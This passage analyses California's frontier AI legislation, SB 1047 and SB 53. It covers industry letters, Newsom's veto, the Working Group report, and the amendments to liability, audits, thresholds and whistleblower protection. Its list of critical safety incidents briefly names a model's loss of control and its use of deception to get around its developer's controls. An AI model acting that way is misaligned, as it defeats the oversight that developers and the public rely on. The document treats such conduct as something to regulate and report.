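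Amodei's account of the first benefit was too generous to the amended bill. He wrote that the details of a protocol were "up to" each company, but legislators had refused Anthropic's request on that point. In September 2025 he remembered the bill as stricter, telling KQED that "all these precise tests would be too rigid" and that Anthropic had had "mixed feelings". The 2024 letter had described the company's worries about innovation as "greatly reduced" by the amendments. By the time of the interview, Amodei was endorsing a milder bill, SB 53, which gave him some reason to emphasize the old bill's faults.

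Amodei's first listed concern was about audits. Auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty to take reasonable care, so an auditor working under the Government Operations Agency's binding rules might decide whether a company's precautions were reasonable before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic had wanted courts to decide that after a catastrophe. Amodei did not expect the audits to lead to unnecessary enforcement, but the ambiguous wording worried him.

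He also objected that the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any part of the bill before harm occurred, which he called "a vector for overreach". His other complaints were about smaller requests that legislators had rejected in August. He thought all of these problems were manageable if the executive branch was "judicious", and urged the state not to use the bill's provisions for unrelated goals.

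This largely explains why Anthropic stopped short of endorsing the bill. In July it had promised support only if legislators accepted all its changes, and they had accepted about half. Much of what remained also depended on how an agency and an Attorney General would use powers they did not yet have. Amodei partly blamed the bill's supporters, who he thought had underrated the collateral damage of badly drafted rules "until very late in the process".

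### Who moved after the amendments

OpenAI sent its own letter to Wiener the same day, opposing the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should make the rules for frontier models because they affected national security and competition with China. OpenAI (2024) also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's role and the Board of Frontier Models, but he did not dispute what they required. He objected to a state being in charge of them, which no amendment to a state bill could have changed.

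Amodei had considered the same argument and reached the opposite conclusion. He agreed that Congress might in theory be the better place for such rules, but he did not believe it would act in time.

Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator stayed opposed. Google and Meta both sent Wiener letters of concern, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom on 22 August to veto the bill if it passed, calling its requirements premature and a duplication of federal work. Another coalition's letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, cited one of the bill's reductions as a reason to reject it, complaining that CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, had shrunk to "a mere feasibility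 study". Pluribus News reported that a Senate analysis counted more than three opponents for every supporter.

The amendments earned some praise from members of Congress but changed no positions. Eight House Democrats from California had written to Newsom on 15 August, before the committee acted, and asked him to veto the bill if it reached him unchanged. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote again on 19 August to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited Wiener with "great improvements" and singled out the new public reporting as a gain in transparency, but still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They argued that the science of testing models was too immature to support such a law, and that the way to stop people from building weapons was to control the physical materials. They also feared that open-source development would move to other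 states, and thought California should defer to Congress on this subject. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill and called it "ill informed".

The bill did gain the support of Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models. White and Korte of Politico, in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), call him an unlikely ally because he had once described Wiener as an "utter scumbag", but they do not connect his support with the August amendments. Astral Codex Ten guesses that much of the credit for Musk's support belongs to Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI.

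Some employees of the large laboratories disagreed with their employers. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* quotes staff of leading AI companies who told Newsom that the bill's requirements were "feasible and appropriate". DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported on 26 August that two former OpenAI researchers had written a letter criticising the company's opposition. Anthropic was the only large developer whose position clearly shifted because of the amendments, from "support if amended" to a cautious judgment in the bill's favour.

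The California Legislature still passed the bill. The Assembly approved it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval by 30 to 9 on 29 August. (Astral Codex Ten gives 49 to 15 and 29 to 9.) The Senate had passed a stricter version by 32 to 1 in May. The bill lost votes there even though it had become milder, presumably because the campaign against it had grown. The Senate's majority was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's was about six votes short of the required two-thirds.

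### The veto message and the concessions

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers should have safety protocols, and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He also agreed with Amodei that the state might be right to act alone if Congress did nothing, which contradicted the central argument of OpenAI's letter.

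Newsom's veto message does not criticise the subjects on which Wiener had conceded most, which were liability, penalties, audits, the shutdown duty and the Board of Frontier Models. It mentions the board only when describing the bill. Newsom's call for enforceable consequences fits poorly with the August amendments, which had removed most of the fines a developer could face before harm occurred.

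His main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their cost and the computing power used to train them. "Smaller, specialized models" might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". The August amendments had not changed this approach.

Wiener had made the bill more open to this criticism in June, when he deleted the alternative test based on performance. That test would have covered a cheap general-purpose model that performed as well as the largest ones, but probably not a small model built only for biology, because the test relied on common benchmarks. Wiener would have had to regulate small developers to meet Newsom's objection in full, and the start-ups and investors who opposed the bill would have fought that even harder.

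Newsom's second objection was that the bill did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replies that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, telling people what it is and following it. That is a fair answer to "stringent", though the bill also required testing and audits. But Newsom was right that the bill ignored how a model was used, since a developer of a covered model had the same duties whether customers used it to diagnose patients or to write birthday cards.

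Wiener had deliberately designed the bill this way. Suppose one company trains a model, and a terrorist group then adapts it to help make a pathogen. A rule based on use would apply to the terrorist group, which would not comply. Astral Codex Ten makes this point with al-Qaeda as the example. Rules based on use suit hiring software or medical tools, where the user is a business that regulators can find, but they do little against the deliberate misuse that worried Wiener. The two approaches could have coexisted in separate laws, but no concession could have met the objection without turning SB 1047 into a different bill.

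Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on evidence. He faulted the bill for not being informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a phrase he did not define, and pointed to forthcoming guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and risk analyses under way in his own administration. Lofgren and Eshoo had made much the same complaint in August. Wiener could have answered it only by offering to delay the bill, not by redrafting it, because it amounted to a request to do the research first.

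The August text came closest to meeting the governor's demand that a framework "keep pace with the technology" because it provided for yearly updates to the computing threshold and the state's guidance. Newsom's veto message does not mention these updates. Amodei had told Newsom that the best answer to fast progress was "very adaptable regulation", and he still judged the amended bill worth having on balance.

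The remaining objection, that the bill would hurt innovation, was the one developers cared about most and the one that concessions to them could best answer. It takes up half a sentence of the veto message, a warning that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill in his veto message both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The two criticisms are compatible, because a rule based on model size can burden harmless uses of a large model and miss a dangerous small one. But if Newsom believed this, he would presumably want small, dangerous models regulated too, and he did not propose that.

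### Were the stated reasons the real ones?

Newsom's public remarks before the veto suggest that he had real doubts about the bill. At a Salesforce conference on 17 September, he said he was weighing which AI risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024). His veto message made the same distinction twelve days later. In the month before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen AI bills, including rules on political deepfakes and performers' digital likenesses. These bills regulated particular uses of AI, which was the approach he said he preferred.

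He was also willing to defy technology companies on other subjects. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) lists a 2024 law against addictive feeds for children, which the Chamber of Progress opposed, and a 2022 children's privacy law, over which the trade association NetChoice sued the state. Neither law threatened the training of new AI models, so they are limited evidence of how he would treat a bill that did.

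Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 in September 2025 counts against the objection to size. SB 53 again defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Like SB 1047, it leaves out small, specialised models. Because SB 53 requires less of developers, one could consistently accept it and still think SB 1047 too demanding for ordinary uses of large models. But the worry about a false sense of security applies equally to both bills, and it did not stop Newsom from signing SB 53.

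One reason to think pressure influenced the veto is that many of Newsom's allies opposed the bill. White and Korte name among them the investor Ron Conway, who had supported both Newsom and Wiener. They also report that opponents hired leading lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to the governor. Lofgren wrote to Newsom and personally lobbied state legislators before a key vote. Pelosi, who was close to Newsom, praised the veto less than an hour after he announced it. She may also have opposed the bill because Wiener was likely to compete with her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress.

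The Los Angeles Times reports that Conway and several other technology executives and investors each gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the attempt to recall him. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, though that covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047. Transformer, which supported the bill, adds that Andreessen Horowitz hired the Newsom confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist, and that Conway reportedly lobbied hard against the bill and seemed to threaten Wiener's career. Conway's investments do not fully explain his position, since by the same account he owned stakes in both OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and Anthropic, which leaned towards it.

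Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for a politician considering a run for president. The bill also had influential supporters, including Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and well-known Hollywood figures. According to Astral Codex Ten, Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording people on both sides had worked out together.

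Several writers treat the reason for the veto as settled. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) calls it the result of an industry pressure campaign, and Astral Codex Ten dismisses Newsom's stated reasons, relying on anonymous sources who had worked to pass the bill. CSET's *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, is more careful, and reports both Newsom's explanation and the lobbying and congressional opposition that observers thought important. The reporting shows that opponents had access to Newsom and that he had reasons to want their goodwill. None of these accounts documents a promise or a threat to him.

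On stage in September, Newsom spoke mostly about keeping California's lead in the industry, saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that". He gave that concern far less space in his veto message than he gave model size. Days before the veto, he told the Los Angeles Times that on a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been half joking, but the remark suggests that the right caller could still have persuaded him.

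The most likely explanation combines the two readings. Newsom had long been wary of rules that might weaken California's position, and the state budget depends heavily on the incomes of people who work in technology, so he had reason to worry about the bill without pressure from donors. He already leaned against it, and the campaign gave him more reasons to veto it and made signing it politically riskier. The objections in his message were probably sincere, but his objection to regulating models by size looks more like a justification than the deciding reason.

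On either reading, the August concessions had little chance of saving the bill. They dealt with penalties, perjury and the new regulator, and Newsom complained about none of these in his veto message. They also did not win over the investors, members of Congress and companies whose opposition would have hurt him politically if he had signed. They did win a cautious letter from Anthropic, a leading developer, in which the company told Newsom that the amended bill was workable but admitted to being unsure. After the veto, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the final version "a promising first step" in a post that KQED quotes.

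Newsom announced the same day that a group of experts would help the state work out better safeguards. The first leader of the group he named was Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill, told Politico she doubted that anything meaningful would come of the effort.

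## SB 53 begins without liability (October 2024 to July 2025)

Teri Olle had doubted that Newsom's expert group would lead to anything meaningful, but in July 2025 she testified for SB 53, which Wiener had based largely on the group's report. From the start, the bill lacked the three strongest parts of SB 1047: liability for harm, a ban on releasing a dangerous model and a supervisory board. Opponents therefore never had to negotiate their removal in committee.

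### The Working Group and its report

Newsom chose three people to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They released a draft in March 2025 and, after taking in public comments, the final report on 17 June (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) takes no position on any particular bill.

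In his veto message, Newsom had asked for regulation based on empirical evidence. The Working Group agreed, but it counted simulations, theory and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as observed harm. It argued that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without seeing one explode. The group also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

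The report mainly recommended transparency. It found that developers disclosed too little about how they acquired data, how they kept models safe and secure, what tests they ran before release, and what happened afterwards. It compared this with the tobacco industry, where companies had suppressed research on their products, but said the comparison did not imply that AI companies had the same motives.

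Since developers don't know everything about their own models, the group also wanted outsiders to evaluate the models. In passages the privacy committee later quoted, it argued that independent evaluators are more numerous and more diverse than a company's own staff, and have no commercial ties to the company. It recommended "safe harbors", legal protection for people who do this work. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. The group therefore suggested that legislators consider also protecting employees who report risks in good faith.

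The report proposed requiring developers to report incidents that occur after release and allowing users to do so voluntarily. According to the report, existing agencies could handle many of the problems this revealed, and a review of their authority would show whether they needed new powers.

The group partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. It concluded that computing power might work best as a first filter for picking out developers who deserve a closer look, and that the state should be able to change the threshold or replace computing power with another measure. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling, and newer models gained ability from extra computing while in use, which a threshold based on training does not count. The group also advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already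 do with a search engine or other older technology.

None of the report's eight principles calls for new liability, a power to stop a release or a new regulator. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* found "any serious discussion of legal liability" notably absent. One passage in the report suggests that companies might reduce their "liability exposure" by having outsiders verify their safety claims, but it treats liability as a risk companies already face and does not discuss whether California should increase it.

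Transformer also writes that the recommendations "mostly mirrored" the policies Newsom had vetoed, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) makes a similar comparison. The comparison holds for published protocols, whistleblowers and outside checks. But SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the report's principles contain nothing comparable.

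### Whistleblowers and a computing cluster

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, though MultiState dates the introduction to February. For its first months the bill consisted of two of the least disputed parts of SB 1047: a public computing cluster called CalCompute and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored both bills, argued for the cluster at a hearing in July. She told legislators that Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips that AI research needs, while Microsoft had 1.8 million.

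Some supporters of SB 1047 were disappointed that the new bill had no reporting or auditing requirements, according to MultiState. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had fought SB 1047, took no position on this version, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May. The senators had not yet considered requiring developers to publish safety information.

Wiener had indicated that he was waiting for the Working Group. He circulated an outline soon after its final report and announced the expanded bill in early July. The US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have largely blocked states from enforcing their own AI laws. Wiener called the new text a "working draft" and invited comments.

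### The July text

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the 16 July hearing, gives the fullest account of the expanded bill. The 8 July text covered "large developers", defined as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027 the Attorney General could redefine the term, but could not extend it to smaller developers or those well behind the frontier without new legislation.

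The bill required large developers to write, follow and publish a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe "in specific detail" how the company tested for catastrophic risks, what it did to reduce them, how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments, how it protected unreleased models from theft, and how it managed the dangers of using its models internally. With each new or substantially modified model, the company also had to publish a transparency report giving the results of its risk assessments and the access it had allowed outside testers. The bill set no standard for any of these measures, so a company with weak tests could comply by describing them accurately and carrying them out.

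Catastrophic risk meant a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. SB 1047 had set its damage threshold at $500 million. Developers also had to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General, and members of the public could do so. The bill listed four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), or unauthorised access or changes to them;
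- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death, injury or damage;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this.

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the July text of SB 53, before and after the privacy committee's amendments.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53, after the committee |
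|---|---|---|---|
| Harm caused by a model | Duty of reasonable care; penalties of up to 10 or 30 percent of computing cost | No new liability | Unchanged |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed; developer publishes its reasons | Allowed; developer publishes its reasons for every release |
| Supervision | Board of Frontier Models | No board | Unchanged |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement | Developer discloses whether it can |
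| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Third-party audits | From 2026 | None | From 2030 |
| Fines on developers without harm or imminent risk | None | Yes, amount left blank | Yes, up to $10,000, or up to $100,000 for a knowing violation |

The second row shows how far Wiener had moved. Under the July text of SB 53, a developer that expected a release to pose a catastrophic risk could go ahead if it published its reasoning, explained how it had made the decision and admitted the limits of its assessments. The state could not block the release, though few companies would want to publish such a document, and the embarrassment might well prevent some releases.

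### "No liability"

MultiState reports that Wiener ended a social media message about the new text with "No liability". According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he told members at the July hearing that there was no new liability for harms and added, "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill". His office repeated the point in September in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

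California's ordinary negligence law still applied, and SB 53 expressly left existing rights and remedies alone. But unlike SB 1047, it did not let the Attorney General seek a penalty tied to a model's training cost when the model caused harm, and it did not give courts a list of factors for judging reasonable care. Transformer points out that victims might still benefit, because published protocols would create a public record of developers' safety practices, which could help a jury decide what a reasonable company does.

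Wiener's statement was also compatible with penalties for developers. The Attorney General could fine a company for breaking the act's own rules, including the requirement to follow the company's own protocol. SB 53 therefore restored some of the power to act before harm occurred, which legislators had removed from SB 1047 in August 2024.

The developer in the earlier example, which spends $200 million on computing power and skips its promised tests, would have risked a fine of up to $20 million under the July 2024 text of SB 1047 and usually none under the final text. SB 53, with the amounts that the privacy committee added, allowed a fine of up to $100,000, or 0.05 percent of the model's computing cost, for a knowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. If the violation did create such a risk, the maximum was $1 million the first time and $10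 million after that.

The Attorney General therefore regained the power to punish a company for skipping its tests, but the penalty was one that a large company would hardly notice. SB 53 also left out the Attorney General's express power under SB 1047 to ask a court for an order against a developer. Such an order might have kept a model off the market until the company had run the tests.

### Whom were the cuts meant to satisfy?

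Wiener told the July hearing what the new bill was about, but not why he had given up liability. There are three plausible answers.

The official explanation for leaving out liability is that Wiener was following the Working Group's report. He presented the July text as an implementation of the report, and reminded the committee that the group had included one of SB 1047's most vocal opponents. But the report had not advised against liability, a ban on dangerous releases or a board. The bill also did not yet address third-party audits, which the committee's staff called "a key element of the Working Group Report". If Wiener had simply been following the report, he would probably have included some form of outside check. The report made a bill without liability easier to defend, but it doesn't explain why he chose to write one.

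SB 53 more likely began without liability because of the governor. Wiener told the hearing that, given the veto, he had to "make sure that the Administration is going to be on board", and that he hoped to send Newsom a bill the governor could be proud of. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, advised him to look at Newsom's veto message.

But Wiener's cuts did not match Newsom's stated objections. In his veto message, Newsom had objected to regulating models by size, which the July text still did. He had not objected to liability or the board. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the message to Wiener on the size issue and added that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown what a smaller developer could build. On 16 July, Wiener said his talks with the administration had begun, so they were at an early stage at most when he wrote the draft, and he was presumably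 guessing at what Newsom would sign.

He could look to the developers for that, since their opposition had made SB 1047 politically difficult for Newsom to sign. Ronak Daylami, the Chamber's lobbyist, told the committee that Wiener's office had been talking with the Chamber since before he introduced SB 53. In a letter, her coalition thanked him for the bill's approach to transparency and liability compared with SB 1047's. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said companies often told her that they knew their products best and knew how to write safety protocols. She said the bill was based on that idea, since developers would define their own protocols, publish them and then have to follow them. Transformer similarly describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the report "without spooking industry critics".

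Legislators had refused five of the requests about SB 1047 in Anthropic's letter of July 2024. The July 2025 text of SB 53 met four of them, at least in substance. It let companies decide what their protocols contained, within a list of topics, and dropped the customer checks for computing clusters. It had no catch-all for other harms of comparable severity, and it gave developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident. Only the whistleblower rules remained broader than Anthropic had wanted. The 15-day limit was a choice, since New York's legislature had just passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with a limit of 72 hours. None of this proves that Anthropic had asked again.

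Wiener most likely made the cuts to get Newsom's signature and used the developers' complaints to judge what that would take. His public statements directly support the first claim. The second is an inference from the text and his contacts with industry.

Some groups still opposed the bill after the cuts, though Bauer-Kahan remarked that the line of opponents was shorter than the year before. The Chamber and TechNet opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. They argued that companies would have to publish security details that could help attackers, and that the definitions of risk were too broad. The Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. In its letter, it criticized the bill's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but that threshold was in SB 1047, not in the July text of SB 53. Wiener told the committee that some people in the industry would oppose even "the most minimal thing",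 and this letter lends his claim some support.

### The committee adds audits

The privacy committee made one large change in the other direction. Its amendments, which Wiener accepted, would require every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year, starting in 2030. The auditor would check whether the company had substantially complied with its own protocol and identify any passages too vague to judge compliance against. The second task was useful because the bill let companies write their own protocols, and a company could easily comply with a vague one.

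The staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They acknowledged that few qualified auditors existed, a concern also raised in public comments on the Working Group's draft. They set the date at 2030 to give the market four years to grow, and argued that a legal requirement would itself help create that market.

These audits were weaker than those in SB 1047. Developers would no longer have to publish the reports. The auditor would send the Attorney General a "high-level summary", which the public could not obtain under the state's records law, and the Attorney General would include anonymised findings in a yearly report. The state would no longer write binding rules for auditors.

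The audits also differed somewhat from the testing the Working Group had praised, in which large numbers of outsiders with no commercial ties to the developer test its models. The committee's auditors would check a company's compliance and be paid by that company. The staff could reasonably argue that audits suited the report's motto, "trust but verify", but the audits went further than the report's text required.

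Daylami objected strongly, telling the committee that nobody understood the technology better than the developers and that "a cottage industry for auditing" would not make anyone safer. The staff analysis had cited audits in New York's RAISE Act as a precedent, but Daylami said the version that New York's legislature passed did not require them.

The committee's other amendments mostly tightened the bill too. They lowered the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50. They also required developers to publish the capability thresholds they used to judge a model dangerous, and to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed one. The main concession limited the bill to companies with annual revenue above $100 million. The staff noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. A developer would also get 30 days to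 correct a first minor violation before it had to pay a fine.

Irwin complained that members had had about a week to digest all this, but she voted for the bill. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports a 9–0 vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official record, *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025), shows 10–0, with five members not voting. Bauer-Kahan had announced seven votes and kept the roll open for absent members, so Bloomberg Law may have counted before the last of them voted. By the final vote in September, the bill no longer included the audit requirement.

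## The September 2025 amendments to SB 53, provision by provision

Wiener amended SB 53 on 2 and 5 September 2025. The amendments dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold for the full duties, narrowed the definitions of risk and incident, and made some disclosures non-public. They kept the bill's central requirement that the largest developers publish a safety protocol and comply with it.

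The Assembly considered the changes large enough to send the bill back to its privacy committee, which heard it again on 11 September. The staff analysis for that hearing, *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), lists thirteen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The committee approved the new text 12 to 1, and the Senate approved it 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

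### Two rounds of amendments

The committee's list combines the two rounds of amendments. John Bennett, the committee consultant who compiled it, also wrote a short Assembly floor analysis of each text, which helps date some of the changes. Bennett's *SB 53* (2025) on the 2 September text already includes the $500 million revenue threshold and no longer mentions audits. In that text, the Attorney General still received incident reports and could redefine who was covered, and contractors still had whistleblower protection. Bennett's *SB 53* (2025) on the 5 September text shows that all three provisions had been removed.

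The changes to the penalties, the incident definitions and the exception for honest mistakes probably came in the second round, but they are harder to date because Bennett's first analysis reuses passages from July. It describes the penalty as "unspecified", although the committee had agreed amounts in July.

For most provisions, the records show whose complaint a change addressed but not who requested it. Wiener told the September hearing that he had worked "with stakeholders including the administration", according to the CalMatters transcript. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Neither attributed a particular change to a particular company. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, Wiener said he couldn't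 speak for them.

The best evidence of what the industry wanted is a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which Bennett's second analysis reprints. The three groups thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but opposed the bill unless he amended it further. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it outright, though the staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

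### Who has to comply

The 2 September text raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million a year. A company with a frontier model and revenue of $300 million therefore no longer has to write a safety protocol. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing is also exempt, as it would have been under the July threshold. Transformer wrote that the change exempted all but the largest companies, such as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

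The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text that Newsom signed, makes the threshold stricter than in the July draft by adding the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. A rich parent company therefore can't escape the full duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

At the hearing, Dixon asked whether dangerous actors with less revenue would stay "under the radar". Wiener conceded that he was striking a balance, and said he did not want to put the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI. The three trade groups had objected to any threshold based on a developer's size, rather than asking for a higher one, and quoted the Working Group's warning that such rules "may inadvertently ignore key players". The July figure of $100 million matched one in Anthropic's proposal for transparency rules. The records do not show who wanted it raised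 to $500 million.

The 5 September text created a lower tier of "frontier developers", which have trained a frontier model but earn less than $500 million. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* explains this tier as a response to the governor's complaint, in his 2024 veto message, about dangerous models from small developers. These companies must publish a transparency report before releasing a model. Wiener told the committee the report would contain "basic high level safety details", but none of the required items concerns testing or catastrophic risk. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

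Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. However, the civil penalties clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignores these duties faces no fine under the act, although an employee could still sue it for retaliation. The new tier does little to answer Newsom's objection, which concerned small, specialised models. These remain outside the law whoever makes them.

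Wiener also narrowed the range of models that a company's protocol must cover. Under the July text, a covered company's protocol applied to its foundation models in general, and the company had to explain which ones it left out and why. The signed law applies the protocol only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training by the developer. If a large company used a more efficient method to train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations that was as capable as one above that threshold, it would not have to publish a risk assessment for that model. The whistleblower rules also cover smaller models, as Wiener pointed out, but only at companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

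### Who can update the definitions

A threshold set at a fixed number of computing operations will become outdated, so the July text had let the Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The 5 September text replaced this power with a yearly report from the state's Department of Technology. The department must consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, then recommend to the Legislature whether to change the definitions. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

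The recommendations have no legal force. If the department finds that models trained with 10^25 operations have become dangerous, those models stay outside the law until both houses pass a new bill and the governor signs it. Developers gained certainty, because no official can bring more companies or models under the law without a public debate in the Legislature. But they also lost the chance that an Attorney General would use the same power to release companies from the law as the frontier advanced.

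If this change was made for Newsom's benefit, it was an odd one. His veto message had demanded rules that keep pace with the technology, and the Working Group had recommended a mechanism for replacing thresholds altogether. An annual report could be considered such a mechanism, and the committee's staff noted that the department may suggest measures other than computing power or revenue. The records do not identify anyone who asked for the change.

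### The dropped audits

The September amendments removed the requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030, including the summary that auditors would have sent to the Attorney General.

In its place, the law has two disclosure rules. A large developer's protocol must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its transparency report for each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none may say so. The September amendments also removed the July text's requirement to give details of any outside assessment, such as whether the evaluators were independent and what restrictions the company had placed on them.

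Removing the audits changed nothing for the law's first four years, since none would have taken place before 2030. The long-term loss is greater, because without an auditor no outsider has a right to see the records that would show whether a company ran the tests it promised. Transformer wrote that enforcement was now "more 'trust' than 'verify'", and that catching violations would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers.

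The records come close to showing who was behind the removal of the audits. The Chamber of Commerce's lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, had attacked the audits at the July hearing, and the committee's September analysis lists their removal first among the changes made for opponents. The committee also acknowledged there that the audits had "aligned with the Working Group's emphasis" on independent evaluation. Billen's claim that the final round brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations is therefore hard to accept for the September changes as a whole, though he may have meant only the second round.

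### Who may speak up

Removing the audits made insiders more important, but the 5 September text protected fewer of them. The July version had covered employees, outside firms that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, and those firms' staff. The signed law protects only a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

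The committee's staff explained that this left contractors without protection under the act, including auditors and "red-teamers", the specialists whom companies hire to attack a model and find its weaknesses. A contractor who finds that a model can help design a pathogen, and sees the developer release it anyway, can report this to the Attorney General, but the act does not void a contract that forbids the report.

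Employees outside a developer's safety team have more protection than it appears. General California law already protects workers who report violations of the law, and SB 53 states that this covers employees who report violations of SB 53, whether or not they work on the safety team. Because the act makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own protocol, a marketing manager who reports such a breach is protected. This is the case that had worried the Working Group. The act does not protect the manager for reporting a serious danger that involves no violation.

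Safety staff can report dangers as well as violations, but the September amendments raised the standard for reporting dangers. Under the July text, an employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The final text requires reasonable cause to believe that they pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from such a risk. The trade groups objected that even this wording was too subjective, and argued that the state should not write whistleblower rules for a single industry.

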